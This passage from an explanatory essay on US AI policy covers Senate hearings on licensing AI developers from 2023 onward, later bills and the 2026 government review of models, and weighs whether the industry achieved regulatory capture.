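Lindsey Graham of South Carolina was the keenest on licensing. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and he wanted an agency that could put an AI company out of business by withdrawing its licence. Peter Welch of Vermont made the same comparison near the end, and Altman called it a great analogy. Altman gave both men the support of an industry witness, but their interest in regulation had other sources. Welch had introduced a bill for a new digital regulator the year before, when he was still in the House, and Graham came to licensing through his anger at social media companies, which were protected from lawsuits by people their products had harmed.

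Hirono couldn't picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI. When Altman suggested labelling AI-generated images, she pointed out that labelling didn't require licensing. She accepted his point about AGI but added that by then the possible harms would be major.

Marcus supported licences but wanted them modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs. A developer would have to make a safety case showing that its product's benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would review it. After release, an agency would monitor the product and could order a recall. Marcus was most concerned about how many people a system would reach. He said a company might release something to a million or even ten million people, but shouldn't release an unreviewed system to a hundred million. Unlike Altman's licences, this rule would have covered the chatbots of 2023.

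IBM disagreed with OpenAI. Montgomery argued for "precision regulation", in which the government regulates particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Congress would define the high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and for the riskier uses they would publish assessments of their systems' performance, including tests for bias. An algorithm used in an election, for example, would come with disclosures about its data and performance. Existing agencies could start on this at once, and Montgomery did not want to delay action on present harms while Congress created a new agency. She compared her approach to the European Union's AI Act, which was then a draft.

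Graham could not understand how anyone could oppose an agency for perhaps the most transformative technology ever. Hirono had a better objection. The same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it is difficult to sort systems by use. Booker added that nobody yet knew all the riskiest uses. Under questioning, Montgomery conceded that some tools might need a licence and agreed with Booker that one could imagine the need for a specialised agency. Even so, the two companies testifying had proposed different remedies, so licensing was OpenAI's framing of the problem rather than the whole industry's.

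Hawley doubted that an agency would stay independent of the companies and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He instead proposed a federal right of action, a law guaranteeing that anyone harmed by AI could sue, alone or as part of a class. Altman seemed puzzled and said he thought people could sue already, though clearer laws would be good. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take ten years and that existing law doesn't cover some harms, such as mass-produced misinformation. Hawley asked Marcus if he really thought the courts were slower than Congress. The summary from Hawley's office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), covers privacy, manipulation, elections and lawsuits, but not licensing or extinction.

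### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Less than four months later, Hawley backed a licensing plan. The legal blog Inside Privacy (2023) reported that he and Blumenthal announced their framework for AI legislation on 8 September, and that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. The framework, kept in the policy database AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), is a short outline with five headings, the first of which calls for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

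The outline adopts much of what Altman proposed, including a new regulator, testing before release and audits. It also goes further, in ways OpenAI can't have welcomed. It would cover "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" and gives GPT-4 as an example, the kind of model Altman had told Hirono he did not mean. It would also cover models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which brings in part of IBM's approach. The outline includes the private right of action Hawley wanted and states that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. It also includes conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff.

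The outline lists sexual deepfakes, child abuse imagery, election interference, and violations of privacy and civil rights as harms, but not extinction. Blumenthal and Hawley had adopted Altman's remedy for a different problem, so it is misleading to treat existential risk and licensing as a single proposal from the industry to Congress. The idea of licensing also did not come only from companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that its executive director had told the House Science Committee that June that the country might need a new body to "license AI software".

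### Altman in 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, whose Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, had called the hearing to discuss how to beat China. Tech Policy Press's transcript shows Cruz attacking California's bill SB 1047 as a "DMV for AI model registration". He said the bill had been overwhelmingly defeated, but only Newsom's veto had stopped it. When Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to copy Europe and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI, Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

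Tech Policy Press's introduction describes this as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before release. That is too broad, because Cruz had asked about government approval, not companies' own tests. His question was also leading, and few executives would defend anything heavy-handed. Still, a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman had recommended one to the Senate two years earlier. He did not mention that proposal this time or explain how it differed from what Cruz described.

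A few minutes later Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not and that "some policy is good", but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works. He had also told Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense to him, so he still accepted some regulation, but his position on licensing had plainly changed. The mood in the Senate had changed as well. Less than two years after Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licences, Schatz assured the witnesses that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style approval in advance.

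### The law by the end of 2026

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework never became law, and later proposals drew on the idea of a licence without always using the word. A 2024 bill, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have created a new office in the Commerce Department. The Senate referred it to committee. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require developers to submit systems above a compute threshold to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. Altman had called this kind of threshold the easiest, though he had just described this kind of scheme as disastrous.

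The executive branch moved faster than Congress. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four House members, two from each party, asked what legal authority the department had relied on (Office of Congressman Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). OpenAI then limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman announced as "bad news". It released the model widely after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described this as formalising government approval for the release of advanced models, and doubted that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary, given what had just happened to Anthropic. In August a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's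 office (2026) asked the administration which laws it meant to use for such restrictions and which agencies would decide.

By September Altman sounded more comfortable. He called the administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process" (Axios, 2026, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). The same month, senators were negotiating a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It also included a duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

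*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman described in 2023, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Under the July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the government would license the independent organisations that check the largest developers, rather than the developers themselves (Congresswoman Trahan's office, 2026).

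None of the three had passed, so federal law still did not require a developer to hold a licence to build an AI model or release it in the United States. Export controls came closest, since they generally work by requiring a licence to send a product abroad. In practice, OpenAI had waited for the government's permission before a full release, though Congress had never decided which models should need permission, what tests they should pass or on what grounds officials could refuse.

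## Whether the hearings show regulatory capture

A company that asks the government to license its products may hope that licensing will keep competitors out. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of this in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation instead of resisting it because they want protection from new competitors. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, summarises the theory as saying that small, organised groups lobby for rules that benefit them, particularly among the legislators whose committees oversee their industry.

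*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) takes its definition of regulatory capture from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School. Capture occurs when a regulator advances the interests of the industry it is supposed to regulate, or of other special interests, instead of the public's. Because almost anyone who dislikes a regulation can claim that the industry was behind it, Carpenter and Moss proposed a stricter test, which requires an account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted, and evidence that the industry acted to bring this about.

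Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, shorten the definition of regulatory capture to a harmful policy and the industry influence that produced it. They include legislatures as well as agencies, which is essential here because the United States had no AI regulator to capture in 2023. Lobbying doesn't count as capture if it fails or leads to a good law. It also isn't capture when a senator reaches the industry's position independently, as Lindsey Graham largely did on licensing.

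The podcast's account is closest to "cultural capture", a term the legal scholar James Kwak used to explain why financial regulators were so lenient before the 2008 crisis. Kwak argued that officials tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, know socially or admire for their status, even if nobody bribes them or wins an argument. Schumer's remarks about "Sam" fit this description well. But cultural capture is hard to tell apart from honest agreement, and it amounts to capture in the full sense only if it leads to bad policy.

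### Two accusations

Critics of the AI industry use "regulatory capture" for two complaints. One is that large companies want heavy regulation because small competitors couldn't bear it. Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some big technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source software, which anyone can copy and modify. The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar charge that June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's image of Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported bans on alcohol, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because they sold it illegally. Andreessen compared AI executives to the bootleggers and said they hoped for a government-approved cartel. The R Street Institute also uses Yandle's image, but notes that such alliances need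 not be cynical.

Bender, Hanna and Hendrix have the opposite worry, that the industry's access and vocabulary leave the public with too little protection from present harms. Bender and Hanna had touched on one cause in *Scientific American* in August 2023, complaining that too much AI research comes from corporate labs or academic groups with heavy industry funding. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* develops this kind of criticism more systematically. It classifies how large AI companies control the narrative and influence regulation, and draws on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries for remedies such as binding rules on contact between companies and officials.

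If Ng and Andreessen are right, we would expect Congress to pass demanding rules that the largest companies can afford, rather than the weak rules or none that we would expect if Bender and Hanna are right. The accusations also lead to different advice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who rush to regulate will rely on the dominant companies for expertise, and so expose the public to capture. Bender and Hanna see the same reliance on companies, but they want Congress to listen to other experts and act sooner.

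### What a licence would cost a small company

The first accusation depends on costs that don't shrink with the size of the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests, audits and lawyers for a licence cost every developer $5 million. A company with a $1 billion budget would spend 0.5% of it. A start-up with $10 million would spend 50%, and would probably give up. If the law exempts developers below a certain threshold and the start-up falls below it, it pays nothing and the effect disappears.

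Altman had asked for an exemption of this kind at the May hearing, which counts against the view that he wanted to crush start-ups. The exemption still leaves some problems. In the same example, a company with a budget of $100 million that grew past the threshold would suddenly owe 5% of that budget. A licence that the government can withdraw also suits some business models better than others. OpenAI ran its best models on its own servers and could switch them off, but once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, as Meta did in 2023, no agency can get the copies back. The exemption therefore addresses the complaint about small companies better than the complaint about open source.

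Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, made the more moderate point that licensing and testing could benefit established companies like OpenAI. "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder," she said of Altman in The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). His stake is a good reason to check his advice, but a proposal can be right even if it benefits the person who makes it.

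Some evidence also suggests that technology companies don't usually behave as Stigler's theory predicts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says they have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though large ones have exploited existing rules. The paper argues against a central AI regulator, so this concession weakens an argument that would have supported its case.

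### Access to the senators

Bender counted 55 people labelled "tech industry" in Miller's table of guests at the nine AI Insight Forums, so technology companies took a third of the 165 places. Business as a whole had a larger share, because the table lists venture capitalists, defence companies and consultants separately. Miller counted 108 guests at the first six forums, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Thirteen of the 127 guests at the first seven forums came from labour unions.

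These figures show a strong industry presence but not a majority, at least until the last forum. That forum, on national security, had 21 guests, including only two from civil society groups and one from a union. The union's president, Matthew Biggs, reminded the technology companies that their "big bets" on AI would use billions of dollars of taxpayers' money. Attendance figures also do not show who spoke longest or whom the senators believed.

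Hendrix cited Altman's donations, the dinner and the first names as evidence. The Daily Dot reports that Altman gave more than $700,000 in 2020, mainly to the Senate Majority PAC, which works to elect Democrats to the Senate, and to two other Democratic groups. He gave about $224,000 in 2022 and over 30% more in 2023. Massoglia, in *AI in DC*, also describes six-figure support for Biden's 2020 campaign and for Senate Democrats. The biggest gifts came two years before ChatGPT, so they can hardly have been meant to influence hearings about it, though they may well have earned him goodwill.

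The dinner on the eve of the hearing was for House members, so it can't explain how senators treated Altman. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia hosted him and more than a dozen Senate colleagues at a Capitol Hill steakhouse the following evening, after the hearing. In Hendrix's own transcript of the hearing, only one senator, Cory Booker, addresses Altman as Sam. Altman had donated to Booker's presidential campaign. Booker told Altman that he believed in his values, but he also called the concentration of corporate power in technology "really terrifying" and pressed him on it twice.

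Better evidence of access was available. According to the New York Times, Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress by June 2023. He had shown members ChatGPT over breakfast in January and met Schumer in early May. At the hearing, Blumenthal, the chairman, thanked OpenAI and IBM for having met the senators privately and for "helping to guide what we're going to do". Dick Durbin of Illinois said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them, and Blumenthal later called Altman's attitude "so refreshing". Hawley was more reserved and told the newspaper that senators shouldn't be "too laudatory" of OpenAI yet.

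### Warnings at the hearing and the eighth forum

When Senator Peter Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman said it could slow down American industry and burden small companies. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, by which he meant regulation for show, "more like greenwashing", that would keep out "the little players" but change nothing else.

Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", which was one of his reasons for preferring lawsuits. Blumenthal warned that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger", and that companies' scientists would outmaneuver any agency without its own money and scientific expertise. Both senators knew the danger, so it is hard to believe that Altman had simply charmed them into giving him a monopoly. But knowing the danger didn't make them independent, and Blumenthal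 still relied on the companies' private advice.

Guests at the eighth forum also discussed whether alarm about AI was sincere or a bid for regulatory capture. Those who spoke to Miller said that the group quickly rejected the capture theory. This is weak evidence, because the guests included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies under suspicion. Ng and a partner at Andreessen's firm were there too, but nobody recorded whether they repeated their side's accusation or changed their minds. Miller also describes the theory loosely, as the idea either that regulation might stifle innovation or that companies like OpenAI wanted to block competitors, so the guests could have rejected one of these without considering the other.

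In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with people who had less at stake, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not believe American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared that capture would produce weak rules or no rules. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said a regulatory barrier makes little difference when training a model costs a billion dollars. The other said AI companies had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, which is no longer true.

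Wei and colleagues report that in 15 of the 17 interviews, experts pointed to agenda-setting, the power to influence which problems officials consider. One said that attention to generated text and images let companies avoid questions about police, military and surveillance uses. Others described companies telling officials that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China. In seven interviews, experts mentioned the influence of status, and some said that politicians like to be close to a "cool tech CEO". This is close to what Bender, Hanna and Hendrix said on the podcast. However, the sample was small, and the interviewers may have suggested some of the answers by showing people a list of possible mechanisms before asking which were important.

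The study also questions whether companies and investors, including Andreessen's firm, are sincere when they complain of regulatory capture in ways that serve their own interests.

### OpenAI in Europe

OpenAI's conduct in Europe supports the second accusation better than anything in the Senate record. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked senators for regulation, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2022 it had told officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, since this would have brought strict legal duties. OpenAI did not oppose all regulation, and the argument that risk depends on use is a respectable one, which IBM made openly to the Senate. But the company was asking the United States to license future models while asking the EU to regulate its existing ones less strictly.

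Smaller companies lobbied as well. Two experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Mistral, a French start-up. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been a senior French official known for criticising the technology industry, and then lobbied for a provision exempting Mistral from some of the Act's requirements. Andreessen's firm invested in Mistral that December. An exemption for small or open-source developers can therefore also result from industry pressure, a possibility that Ng and Andreessen's version of the theory leaves out.

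### What Congress did next

Schumer and his three co-hosts published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for AI policy. They did not recommend licensing, so the forums did not lead to the barrier that Ng and Andreessen had feared. Their most concrete proposal was to spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development.

Bender and Hanna reviewed the Senate roadmap on 3 June in *Senate Dot Roadmap Dot Final Dot No Really Dot Docx* (2024). Bender said that the roadmap served technology companies far more than anyone else. She noticed that the senators had tried to hear from people who develop, deploy and use AI, but had left out the people it is used on. Hanna called the invitations to unions and civil rights groups "token" and the result "industry friendly". Both recommended a shadow report by 13 organisations, including the AI Now Institute and Color of Change. Bender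 concluded from it that the Senate had ignored a decade of research and that its year of forums was a gift to the companies.

This comes close to an accusation of capture, and the spending proposal does look like something the industry wanted. But the $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body that issued its final report in 2021, so the forums can't have produced it. The industry's influence may have begun earlier, since the commission's chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

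Some of what the hosts said points away from capture. Bender doubted that the senators had understood what they were getting into, and thought they had set up a process that was "in no way going to be informative", which is an accusation of incompetence rather than capture. She also found a few good ideas in the roadmap, including money for NIST to build facilities for testing AI. And the senators supported a comprehensive federal privacy law, the remedy they had been accused on the podcast of neglecting, although they did not pass one.

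It is much harder to establish whether industry pressure caused that failure. Companies did apply pressure. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of AI lobbyists more than doubled in 2023, with industry organisations hiring 85% of them. But the main privacy bill had stalled before ChatGPT existed, and at the May hearing, Senator Chris Coons said that Congress had failed to protect data privacy "even though industry has been asking us" to regulate it. Companies sometimes support a law in public and resist it in private, which Wei and colleagues say is common with AI. Still, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) describes a Congress that routinely gets stuck on technology, including privacy, social media and AI. On Carpenter and Moss's test, then, the second accusation has an account of the public interest and plenty of industry activity, but only a weak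 link between that activity and the missing laws.

The industry's later behaviour counts further against the first accusation. In August 2025 Fortune (2025) reported on Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposed strict AI regulation. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Andreessen had accused AI executives of wanting regulation, but his firm was now funding a campaign against strict regulation alongside one of them. By then Altman had also turned against prior approval.

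The leading companies also disagreed with one another. A June 2026 Fortune headline describes a "$27 million proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI over a congressional seat in Manhattan, whose winner "told them both to get lost". The same month, Semafor reported that OpenAI was promoting uniform laws in key states, which together would work like a national standard. OpenAI would then be regulated on terms it had helped to write, which deserves more suspicion than anything Altman asked for in 2023.

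### The charge against Amodei

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation for the most advanced AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". He had said much the same about Anthropic in October 2025.

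This repeats Ng and Andreessen's accusation, which fits some parts of the plan better than others. The plan would require nothing of start-ups far from the frontier. The waiting period would hurt the leading companies most, which in late 2026 included Anthropic, and would give rivals time to catch up. But a new company that reached the frontier would have to pay for assessments and evaluators that its established competitors could more easily afford. Sacks could also point out that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. An economist of Stigler's school would suspect a cartel when the heads of competing companies want to slow down together.

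They might also all be worried about the same danger. Whether the plan serves the public depends on whether the danger is real and whether the rules would reduce it, and calling the plan "capture" establishes neither. Congress had not adopted the plan by early December, so Sacks was at most predicting capture.
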